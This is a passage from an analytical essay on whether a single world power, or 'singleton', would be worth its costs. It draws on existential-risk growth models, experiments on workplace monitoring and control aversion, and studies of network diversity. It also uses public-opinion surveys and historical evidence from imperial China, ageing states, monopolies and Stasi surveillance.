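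Bostrom's argument also assumes that it is good to create more happy people, and that their lives count equally no matter how far in the future they live. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to object to delay, since a patient who dies next year gains nothing from a cure that arrives in fifty years. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view would have to balance speed against safety.

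### Stopping may not be safe

A singleton might try to avoid new dangers by stopping development at a comfortable level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a reason why this could fail. They call the chance of catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate, δ, and assume at first that it depends only on the level of technology. The chance that civilisation never suffers such a catastrophe is

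S = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard rate from now to the end of time. Civilisation has some chance of lasting only if this total is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. If technology stops at a level where the rate is above zero, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain sooner or later. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having survived halves about every 700 years, and at 0.01 per cent it halves about every 7,000 years.

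The good singleton in the illustration would therefore also fail eventually unless it kept reducing the danger. This explains the strange result at 10,000 years, when the singleton had only a 37 per cent chance of having survived but still looked far better than a world that was almost certainly dead. Both might do much worse than a world that developed until it was safe.

If technology eventually brings safety, getting there faster reduces the total risk. A civilisation that spends 200 years at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year has an 82 per cent chance of surviving that period. If it develops twice as fast and spends only 100 years at that rate, the chance is 90 per cent. Tabarrok's advice to draw faster from the urn of inventions depends on similar reasoning.

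The result may not hold if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from living with it afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing technology is like playing Russian roulette. If each new experiment carries its own risk, hurrying only brings the disaster forward, whereas stopping avoids the risk from all the remaining experiments. A singleton that stopped could then be safer than one that went on. Real technologies involve both kinds of danger. A physics experiment may be harmless once it is over, but the knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as people have it.

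### Buying safety with wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, more hopefully, that rich societies can afford to be careful. In their main example, consumption is C = Ax and the hazard rate is δ = δ₀Aᵅxᵝ, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption left after safety measures and bans, and δ₀ sets the general level of danger. The exponent α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much consuming less reduces it. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1.

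If α is 1 and β is 2, for instance, a society whose technology improves fourfold would face four times the danger if it changed nothing else. If it gave up half of its possible consumption, the danger would return to its original level and people would still consume twice as much as before. If it gave up three-quarters, people would consume as much as before and face a quarter of the original danger. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible planner may let the danger rise at first and then bring it down.

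This argument assumes a single planner. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, a reader quoted Carl Shulman's objection that it treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. The later version makes the same assumption. Rival countries, however, would each be tempted to leave the sacrifice to the others. The model therefore gives a singleton a reason to keep developing, but it gives much less assurance that rival powers would develop safely.

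In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They contrast this with models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, a singleton that wanted only to keep people alive would still have a reason to develop.

Jones returned to the subject in 2024 and asked how much existential risk people should accept for the growth that AI could bring. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he assumed that people must choose between growth and safety. In this kind of model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

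Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being. If each doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, an economy ten times as large brings the total to 8.3. People would then accept up to a 28 per cent chance of extinction for that growth. If well-being can never rise above 7, they would accept no more than about 14 per cent, however much the economy grows.

The same reasoning affects the estimated loss from a singleton. If stagnation halved people's incomes, well-being in the first case would fall from 6 to 5.3, a loss of about 12 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the acceptable chance of tyranny would drop only from 59 to 54 per cent. Stagnation would have to do something worse to halve the value of the future, such as preventing the births of half the people who would have lived, or stopping people from correcting a serious moral mistake.

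### How many people should share the power?

A singleton can have one ruler or billions of voters, and the number may matter because some moral insights could be rare. A recent toy model supposes that most people would not care much how civilisation used distant galaxies. A few would use them for whatever is truly best, and a few others would want to use them for something incompatible with it. If the two minorities divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the value of the future is

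V = B / (B + R)

where B is the number of powerholders who pursue what is best and R is the number of their rivals. If neither group is present, the value is zero.

If one person in 10,000 belongs to each of two minorities and the powerholders are chosen at random, a single ruler gives an expected value of only 0.01 per cent of the best possible future, because the ruler will almost certainly belong to neither minority. With 10,000 powerholders the expected value is about 43 per cent, and with many more it levels off at 50 per cent.

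Concentration does better if any one powerholder could destroy everything. The second column of results below assumes that one person in 100,000 would do so.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

With these numbers, the best size is about 15,000 powerholders, because adding more people mostly adds potential destroyers. But if a singleton's monitoring stopped the destroyers, the results would return to those in the middle column, where sharing power widely does no harm. So the model, if one accepts it, supports strong protection against a few destructive acts, with a great many people deciding everything else, and gives little support to a single ruler.

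Having more powerholders can also help them make deals. If each values a dollar spent on some shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own projects, a joint contribution is worthwhile only if at least 1,000 of them take part. But more powerholders with different values may find more to fight about.

The rates are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Estimates of the share of people who would pursue what is best could reasonably range from one in four to one in a million. If it were one in four, with equally many rivals, the result would already be 25 per cent with a single ruler and almost 50 per cent with a council of ten. The model also treats powerholders as a random sample of humanity. Members of a group that seized power together would probably be far more alike, so the group would have less moral diversity than its size suggests.

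### What the calculations leave out

Replacing an uncertain probability with its average can mislead. Suppose the annual risk without a singleton is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the average chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 53 per cent rather than 37, because civilisation is very likely to survive if the lower figure is true. The acceptable chance of tyranny then falls from 59 to about 42 per cent. Someone who is unsure how dangerous the world is should therefore be less willing to gamble on a singleton than someone who is certain of the average.

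The break-even calculation also assumes that only a singleton can become a permanent tyranny. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* compares a state to a plastic ruler pressed from both ends, which stays straight under light pressure but suddenly bends one way or the other when the pressure is too strong. Advanced technology might similarly push ordinary states into lasting tyranny or lasting anarchy. No data support this analogy. But if a world without a singleton had a 20 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, the acceptable q for a singleton would rise from 59 to about 67 per cent.

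Tyranny and stagnation are probably connected too. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance under a singleton, and stagnation halves the value of whatever future remains. Over 1,000 years, the singleton is worth about 54 per cent of a perfect future if the two are independent. If they always occur together, it is worth 63 per cent, because stagnation does no further harm to a future that tyranny has already made worthless. If they never occur together, it is worth 50 per cent. All three figures are above the 37 per cent for a world without a singleton, so the correlation matters less than the time horizon. But stagnation could also make tyranny more likely, as Caplan suggested, or prevent people from inventing defences, which would change the probabilities themselves.

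Values are even harder to put into a formula. Alesina and Spolaore's model takes people's preferences as given, but Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, points out that politics and economic conditions also shape people's values. A singleton could use schools and propaganda to make everyone want the same things. In the model, this would bring ga/k below 8 and make a single world state efficient, even if people had disagreed much more beforehand. The formula gives the same result whether people came to agree by arguing freely or because their ruler made them agree.

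## Experiments and surveys on monitoring, group diversity and consent

Any estimate of a singleton's costs depends on guesses about how people would behave under it. Small-scale experiments can test some of these guesses, such as whether people stop trying new things when they are watched, or whether separate groups find better solutions than one large group. Surveys can measure how much control people say they would accept.

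### A curtain in a phone factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a factory in southern China, then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Its managers could see across the floor, hats of different colours showed everyone's job, and computers tracked output in real time. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students discovered that the workers had developed faster ways to do their jobs but were hiding them. When a manager came near, the workers went back to the slower official method.

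A worker later told another of Bernstein's students that the workers could be much more productive with a curtain around the whole line, so Bernstein tried it. He chose two lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 worked in the open. The table gives the average number of defect-free devices per hour.

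| Crews | Before the curtains | After |
|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| In the open | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Crews behind curtains gained about 25 devices an hour, or 11.5 per cent, compared with the other crews. Bernstein estimates a smaller gain, around 7 or 8 per cent, after allowing for differences between individual lines.

People sometimes work harder just because they know researchers are studying them. But the night crews thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and their output rose at least as much. A bigger weakness is that the curtains surrounded only two lines, so something peculiar to those lines could have affected the result.

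The workers gave roughly equal credit to three changes: they could fix small problems on the spot, they could try out ideas before defending them to managers, and fewer people interrupted them. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, for example, workers copied down the computers' English error messages, which most of them couldn't read, and an engineer helped to translate them. The workers could then fix some faults without waiting for help.

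This supports part of the argument that monitoring causes stagnation. People may hide useful ideas from an authority that blames them for breaking its rules, even when the authority badly wants new ideas, as this company did. Under total monitoring they could not work on such ideas in secret, so they might never develop them.

However, the curtain hid only the workers' methods. The company still counted every device, and managers could walk in whenever they liked. After about a month its analysts noticed the higher output, and many people went inside to see what had changed. A singleton that looked only for weapons would similarly have no reason to care how anyone assembled a phone. It might avoid most of the harm Bernstein found if people believed it would ignore their smaller offences, though experience had taught the workers not to expect this of their managers.

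### How people respond to control

A singleton would also forbid some things, and people may resent a restriction even if it hardly affects them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a game in which an employer could require a small minimum effort from a worker. Some workers who would have done much more than the minimum did less once the employer imposed it.

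In later experiments, resentment of control sometimes outweighed the benefits of control and sometimes didn't, according to *State Coercion and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020). One possible reason can be seen in the payoffs of their version of the game. A worker chooses an effort from 1 to 10. At effort 1, the worker gets 99 points and the employer gets 1. At effort 7, each gets 75, which is the largest combined total. The employer can require an effort of at least 3, which guarantees the employer 29 points.

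Suppose selfish workers always do as little as they can, while willing workers choose 7 if the employer trusts them and 3 if not. The employer gets 29 points from each worker by imposing the minimum. Without it, the employer gets 75 from each willing worker and 1 from each selfish one. Imposing the minimum therefore earns the employer more if fewer than about 38 per cent of workers are willing, and less if more are, so its success could depend on the group.

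The average response to a rule matters less to a singleton than to an employer. A rule that stops one person from releasing a pathogen may be worth having even if it makes millions of others less helpful. But some of those others might have reported a suspicious neighbour or admitted to a laboratory accident, and without their help a singleton has to rely more on its cameras.

In 2011, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer ran the game online with 721 working people from the former East and West Germany to test whether people resent control less if they grew up with a lot of it. Among people born before 1980, East Germans were less likely than West Germans to cut their effort in response to control. Among younger people, who had mostly grown up after reunification, there was no significant difference. When employers imposed no control, people from both parts of the country worked about equally hard. Older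 people who had moved from one part to the other still behaved like those they had grown up with.

All the participants were graduates, and only four won any money, so the numbers may not apply to Germans in general. But if the pattern is real, people under a singleton might gradually stop resenting its restrictions. This would reduce the hidden cost of control, though it could also remove a warning that the restrictions were excessive. The results for younger East Germans give some reason to hope that people soon come to dislike control again once it ends, but under a permanent singleton it might not end.

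The effect of control also seems to depend on how difficult the work is. In *Adverse effects of control?* (2024), an experiment with online workers, introducing control reduced performance on difficult tasks but not on simple ones. If this holds more widely, control by a single world power might leave routine production unchanged but reduce some of the work that leads to discoveries.

Other experiments are more encouraging for a singleton. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that people resent control even when they and the controller stand to gain from the same result, which suggests that even a benevolent ruler could cause resentment. But control did less harm when it came from a rule set in advance for everyone than when the controller singled out an individual. Total monitoring would apply to everybody, so people might take it less personally than being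 monitored by a boss who suspects them.

A remote singleton might also do less damage than a local official with the same powers. In a game about workplace hierarchies, workers gave an average of 29.8 points when nobody controlled them, 24.3 when the chief executive did (about 18 per cent less) and 22.4 when their supervisor did (about 25 per cent less).

In most of these games, control means removing some of a person's options. This is more like an intelligence limit or a ban on certain research than camera surveillance, so the results provide little evidence about monitoring that never leads to restrictions.

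### Does surveillance make people quieter?

Bostrom worries that people who know they are being recorded will avoid unpopular opinions. Elizabeth Stoycheff tested something close to this in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some participants that the US government monitors online activity, showed them a Facebook post about American air strikes, and asked how willing they would be to comment on it. After the reminder, people who thought most others disagreed with them were less willing to speak, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified.

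Stoycheff's result complicates the case for a benevolent singleton. It suggests that trusting the watchers does not necessarily protect free discussion, because people who approve of surveillance may be the ones who conform. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do right after being reminded of surveillance. People who had worn a camera since childhood might hardly think about it, so the effect on them could be weaker.

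*Privacy Research and Best Practices* (2016), the National Academies' summary of a workshop for American intelligence agencies, reports more reassuring evidence from a former Google researcher. Google had built a page that showed users the search history it had recorded. Some staff feared that users would be shocked and leave, but the researchers found no sign of this, and many users said the page made them feel more trust and control.

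This is weak evidence about surveillance in general. People might keep using Google but stop searching for embarrassing illnesses or extreme politics. Google also had a commercial interest in the result and, unlike a government, could not imprison anyone.

### Why partly separate groups can do better

The argument that a world without rivals would stagnate depends on separate societies trying different things. Researchers have studied this on a small scale by changing who can see whose work.

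In a 2007 simulation by the political scientists David Lazer and Allan Friedman, agents searched for good solutions to a complicated problem by adjusting their own solutions or copying one another's. An agent that makes only small improvements to its own solution may get stuck on a mediocre one and never find a much better one. When all the agents could see everyone else's solutions, they improved quickly but soon settled on similar ones. When they could see only their neighbours' solutions, good ideas spread more slowly, so the agents explored more alternatives and did better in the long run.

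Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found a similar result with real people. Groups of six played a computer game in which they mixed ingredients to find a remedy for a virus. The ingredients led to two separate lines of discovery, and players could make the best remedies only by combining the final products of both. In some groups, everyone could see what the others had made. Other groups worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice during the game.

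ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that nobody in the fully connected groups discovered the most complex remedies, compared with 58 per cent of members in the partly connected groups. The 58 per cent probably refers to groups, not members. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* gives a sample of 144 students, which makes 24 groups of six, or 12 groups of each kind if Derex and Boyd divided them equally. Seven of 12 groups is 58 per cent. If the degree of connection made no difference, all seven successes would fall among the partly connected groups in only about one in 440 experiments, so the result is unlikely to be luck even with so few groups.

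Separation let some pairs follow one line of discovery while others followed the other, and the exchanges let somebody combine the two. Without the exchanges, each pair would have had to discover both lines by itself. A later paper, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), found that knowledge accumulates best when a population is neither fully united nor very fragmented.

Derex and Boyd designed their game to reward diversity, because its best remedies required two different lines of work. Some real inventions also require different lines of work, but others mostly require many people to improve the same thing.

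Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a more realistic task. They held 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it was better than their own. Groups with slower communication networks did better in every trial, both in their best solution and in the average quality of their solutions.

### When better connections help

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people, networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones. Players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil, and after each round they could see where three other players had searched and how much oil they had found.

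One possible explanation is that people in the two kinds of study copied each other differently. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated groups of 100 agents in ten networks and varied how the agents copied one another. When agents copied the most successful agent they could see, slower networks did better, as Lazer and Friedman had found. When they copied the most common solution among the agents they could see, faster networks did better.

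Mason and Watts's players seem to have followed the majority to some extent, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of the others had chosen. This slows the spread of a discovery, because one lucky player is not enough to persuade everybody else. Even a well-connected group then has time to explore.

Another possible explanation is how people use their connections. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. An agent could copy a neighbour's solution or ask what the neighbour would do in its position. For example, if a heart specialist and a stomach specialist are treating the same patient and one copies the other's diagnosis, they do no better than a single doctor. If they discuss the symptoms instead, each may notice something the other would have missed.

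A slow network did better when the agents mostly copied, and a fully connected one did best when they mostly asked for advice. On difficult problems, the best solution found by a fully connected group that only copied was worse than the best the same agents would have found working alone. But copying raised the average quality of the agents' solutions, because everyone could benefit from the best discovery. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group could get both advantages by collaborating early and copying later.

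The time allowed may also partly explain why the results conflict. Mason and Watts paid players for everything they found during the 15 rounds, so a decent oil field found early was worth a lot. Lazer and Friedman's slow network did better only in the long run. A singleton that judged its research by the next few years' results might therefore choose to connect everybody, and learn much later that it had given up better discoveries.

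Larger groups can help people learn from earlier generations, too. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people passed skills, such as tying complicated knots, down a chain. Skills improved much more in chains where each newcomer could learn from five people than in chains where each learned from only one. A society that splits into tiny isolated communities may forget what it knows as well as fail to discover new things.

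It is unclear how much this counts against a singleton, because a single ruling power doesn't require a fully connected population. The world now has about 200 states, but scientists and officials in nearly all of them can read one another's work within seconds. A singleton could divide its researchers into teams that met only once a year. Derex and Boyd did much the same with their students. They fully controlled who met whom and used that control to create diversity, so their experiment is also some evidence that a central authority could do so.

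But a ruler, unlike the experimenters, might care a great deal which remedy won. And while the computer gave every solution a score that nobody could dispute, there is no agreed score for a way of life or a moral belief. Akçakır and colleagues also assume that people keep their different skills no matter how much they talk. If a singleton gave everyone the same education, its citizens might have little to teach one another even if they collaborated constantly.

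### What people say they would accept

A singleton would be easier to justify if people agreed to it. Only a few surveys have asked about anything similar, and none of those below asked people whether they wanted a permanent world power that watched everyone.

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, invited the public to choose among the twelve futures in his book, including the gatekeeper and the "1984" surveillance state. He published charts of the first 14,866 people's answers. These people chose to take part, and many had probably heard of the survey through the book or the institute that ran it, so recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not make the results more representative of the public. A random sample of 14,866 people would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure does not apply to this survey.

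The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Seventy-three per cent wanted strong regulation of AI, 12 per cent opposed it, and only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible.

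These results suggest a good deal of support for some kind of intelligence limit, at least for machines, but much less for a permanent one. Fifty-seven per cent wanted to stop the development of "expert-level" AI, 40 per cent until it was safe and 17 per cent for good. The poll did not ask whether people would accept inspectors in laboratories or limits on enhanced humans to enforce a ban.

Respondents' reasons against developing advanced AI included concentration of power and extinction. Someone with both fears might support a ban but oppose creating a single world power to enforce it. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI and gave respondents short descriptions of the technology before asking their opinions, so a different organisation might have got somewhat different answers.

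Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about world government for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), randomly varying the kind of government they described. People were more favourable when it would be democratic or would deal only with global problems such as climate change. The second result matches the conclusion of several of the theoretical arguments that a world authority with a narrow purpose is easier to defend. But a government that deals only with climate change would not necessarily be a singleton, and supporting such a government does not imply consent to cameras in every home.

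In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Marcella Alsan and colleagues used large surveys in 15 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic to find out whether people facing a real danger would give up rights for better public health. Many would, especially those more exposed to the disease, but poorer people were less willing. Information about the choice also changed people's answers, so a government that controlled what people heard about a danger could increase their apparent consent.

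People's willingness to accept a measure also depends on what they have to give up. Near the end of Germany's first lockdown, researchers asked 4,799 people whether they would support various measures, both if they were voluntary and if the government enforced them. A substantial share preferred the voluntary version. Few people reacted badly to compulsory masks, but many objected to a compulsory phone app for tracing infections, the measure closest to total monitoring. People who trusted the government objected less, as did those who had grown up in East Germany.

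A singleton whose safety depends on cooperation has a reason to make as much as possible voluntary. Masks and tracing apps can be useful even if some people refuse them. But a system meant to stop every member of the apocalyptic residual cannot be voluntary, because the people who most need watching would take off their cameras.

### Brief experiments and permanent rule

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and Bernstein's lasted five months. A singleton might last centuries, long enough for even a tiny effect to become large. An economy that grows by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent ends up about 39 per cent smaller after 500 years. No experiment on a few groups of students could detect such a small difference in growth. But people might adapt, so an effect that looks serious in a laboratory could disappear within a few years.

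The participants could also leave. About 6 per cent of the Chinese factory's line workers left each month, or about 27 per cent over five months if everyone was equally likely to leave. Some of those who hated being watched had presumably gone already, so the experiment may have missed the people whom monitoring harms the most. Online workers can quit by closing the window. In a singleton, people who hated the monitoring would have to stay, and might become resigned to it or try to sabotage it.

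Surveys have a related problem, because nobody has lived under the order they ask about. Opinions can change once people experience what they agreed to. Alsan and colleagues found that willingness to give up rights fell gradually during the pandemic before levelling off. The respondents could still protest, vote against their governments, or see how countries with fewer restrictions were doing.

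## Evidence from unified empires and surveillance states

Some empires have united a large share of the world's people for centuries, and some police states have watched their populations closely for decades. This gave effects too slow for a laboratory experiment to detect time to build up. But these places were not chosen at random, so a region that an empire absorbed, or that the secret police watched most closely, may have differed from its neighbours long beforehand.

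### Divided Europe and unified China

For much of recorded history China was the most developed region in the world, yet modern industry began in Europe. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond attributed this partly to Chinese unity. In the early fifteenth century, China sent fleets of huge ships as far as East Africa. Then a court faction opposed to the voyages gained power, and the government ended them and let the shipyards decay. Because one government ruled the whole coast, no other Chinese port could continue the voyages. Columbus, however, could ask several European rulers for ships and needed only one to agree. The king of Portugal turned him down, and the monarchs of Spain also refused at first before agreeing.

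The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar argument about ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). A European thinker who offended one ruler could often move to another's territory or publish there. After the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo, a Dutch publisher printed his last great book. Mokyr also stresses that scholars in rival states wrote to one another and could nearly all read Latin, so a good idea from a small country could reach the whole continent. The groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment similarly worked mostly apart, with occasional exchanges.

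The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the usual counterexample to the claim that large empires stifle invention. Under the Song, Chinese printers developed movable type, sailors steered by magnetic compass and the government issued paper money. But the Song also had dangerous rivals. They fought the Khitan and Tangut states to the north, lost half the country to the Jurchen in 1127, and developed gunpowder weapons largely for these wars. Their history therefore supports both the view that a large empire can be very inventive and the view that rivalry between states encourages invention.

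Timing is a bigger problem for Diamond and Mokyr. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count 37 European states in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. Europe was behind China for most of that period, so division alone cannot explain why it pulled ahead. India was also divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Diamond accepts that a region can be too divided as well as too united, which fits the facts better but is harder to test. Historians have proposed many other causes of Europe's growth, including later marriage, better education, the higher status of merchants and inventors, cheap British coal and the resources of the Americas. With only two main cases to compare, nobody can say with much confidence how much of the difference was due to politics.

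### An empire's cheap peace and costly collapses

Ko and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which doesn't depend on unity discouraging inventors. They model a continent as a line, where each state has one capital and an army that gets weaker the further it marches. If a severe threat comes from one end, a small state at that end cannot afford to defend itself, while an empire can pay for the defence with taxes from the whole continent. If threats come from both ends, a single capital is too far from at least one of them, and two states may do better.

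Nearly all of China's dangerous invaders came from the northern grasslands, while Europe faced Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others from several directions. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the chance that China was unified. China averaged 2.5 attacks per decade, which would account for about 16 to 21 points.

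Unity let a Chinese emperor spend less on keeping the peace, because he did not need to match a dozen neighbouring armies. Low taxes also helped discourage rebellion. But when the empire fell, most of its people suffered at once.

| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign states | Fewer than 80 in total between AD 0 and 1800 | 114 at the same time in 1300 |
| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 |
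| The same, as a share of a bare subsistence income | 6% | 27% |
| Wars before 1750 that killed more than 5 million people | 5 | 2 |

The death tolls are very rough, but they still show the largest disasters clearly. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third. Much technical knowledge then existed only in people's heads, so losing a third of the population could also mean losing some skills. Ko and colleagues conjecture that such interruptions help to explain why China did not industrialise, although one historian thought it had come close in the fourteenth century.

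This argument only partly applies to a singleton. A singleton has no nomads on its border, and it could store its knowledge in thousands of places. But it could still suffer a civil war or apply a disastrous policy everywhere. Another difference is that China united largely because it had a formidable enemy, so its history is evidence about unity under threat rather than unity without rivals.

Europe's division into rival states led to heavy taxes and many deaths, and the Thirty Years War killed on the scale of China's worst conflicts. Europe could survive its frequent wars because most stayed fairly local. If a European ruler had possessed engineered pathogens, the continent's division into a hundred states might not have saved anybody. The comparison with China is therefore little help in judging whether rivalry is still safer than unified rule once a single war can destroy everyone.

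There is also an economic argument for unity. Ko and colleagues cite a growth model by Nils-Petter Lagerlöf in which inventions benefit from the scale of a unified state, while division gives rulers a stronger incentive to innovate. A singleton would have the largest possible scale and the weakest incentive from rivals. Which effect matters more probably depends on how easily ideas already travel between states, and today they travel very easily.

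### Do states become more fragile with age?

Hanson suspects that large systems of government decay as they age. In December 2023 he added a note to *Will World Government Rot?* about a new test of this idea. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

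The result appeared in two datasets, one covering 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and the other 291 societies, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Washington State University reports that the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties lasted at most about 300 years.

In an invented example, a new state has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending each year, rising evenly to 0.8 per cent at age 200 and staying there. The state has about a 70 per cent chance of surviving its first century. If it does, it has a 52 per cent chance of surviving its second, and if it survives that, a 45 per cent chance of surviving each century it enters afterwards. Without ageing, the chance would be the same every century. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found this constant pattern among 42 ancient empires, but it had far fewer cases and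 stopped at AD 600.

Some of the apparent ageing could result from short-lived states missing from the data. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, so a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might well be excluded. Leaving out such early collapses would make young states look safer than they were. Historians may also have failed to record many short-lived states.

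Kemp counts very different events as the end of a state, including Rome's change from republic to empire, some changes of dynasty in China, and the complete collapse of a society. If a better government replaces an ageing one, the old government's fragility may be good for its subjects.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. Their analysis of lifespans cannot show which mattered. Tim Kohler, a co-author, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition.

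A single world power would have no neighbours to annex it, which is a common way for states to end. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, growing neighbours annex about 70 per cent of states. The other 30 per cent break down from within, as the elite outgrows the opportunities open to it. The largest simulated empires have few rivals that could conquer them, but they all break down from within and don't last especially long. The simulation assumes farming societies in which such crises recur, so it can't show that a digital government would have them.

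If a singleton governed worse as it aged, as these states seem to have done, total monitoring might stop the rebellions that used to bring such states down. The singleton could then keep getting worse without ever falling.

### What monopolies do to invention

Economists have far more data on firms than on empires. In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how little firms could charge above their costs, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation followed an inverted U, peaking in industries with moderate competition.

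They argue that when firms are level with each other, more competition gives each a stronger reason to escape the struggle by inventing something. When one firm is far behind, fierce competition leaves it little to gain from catching up, so it stops trying. As competition increases, the first effect dominates until the second overtakes it. The pattern may vary between countries, since in 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation among American manufacturers.

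Hanson cites a 2014 study by Michael Peneder and Martin Woerter that includes the monopoly end of the curve, where a singleton would be. They used data on Swiss firms to estimate how competition and innovation affect each other. Their model settles into one of three states: a secure monopoly with little innovation, a few competitors with a lot of it, or many competitors with little. If governments behave like Swiss firms, a world with a handful of great powers would innovate more than either a singleton or an extremely fragmented world. Hanson also cites a theoretical paper by Flavio Delbono and Luca Lambertini, who found that in the same kind of model, innovation can rise with the number of firms, fall with it, or follow the inverted U, depending on the parameters.

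Some monopolies invent a great deal. Bell Labs, the research arm of America's telephone monopoly, produced the transistor and much else. In 1956 the government made Bell license its existing patents to everyone free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that other firms then built many more inventions on those patents, but not in the market for telephone equipment, where Bell could still keep competitors out.

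A singleton might similarly be a brilliant inventor and still discourage others from improving on its work. The Bell case suggests that sharing the singleton's discoveries would help in areas it left open, such as medicine or farming, but might do little in surveillance or advanced AI, where it could not allow competitors.

The comparison with firms is loose, however. A monopoly still has to obey laws it did not write, and its customers can buy something else or do without. Firms also mostly seek profit, and a monopoly that already earns plenty has less reason to replace its own products. A benevolent singleton would not have that particular reason to avoid innovating.

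### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on close monitoring comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary people who secretly reported on their friends, colleagues and neighbours. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) examined whether people who had lived among more informers were worse off after Germany reunited in 1990.

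Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. The central government made nearly all decisions for the whole country, but each Stasi district office chose how to watch its own territory, so two such counties could have the same laws, industries and history but different numbers of informers. A simple comparison of all counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual.

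They compared only such neighbours. In case some peculiarity of a county had attracted informers, they also predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. As a check, they looked at the same counties in the 1920s and 1930s and found that later differences in spying were unrelated to earlier differences in voting, unemployment or self-employment.

In the average county, about one person in 260 was an active informer. The table gives the estimated effect of adding roughly one more informer for every 700 people.

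| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Lower by a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Intention to vote | Down 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income | Down 84 euros, or about 5% |
| Share of time unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points |

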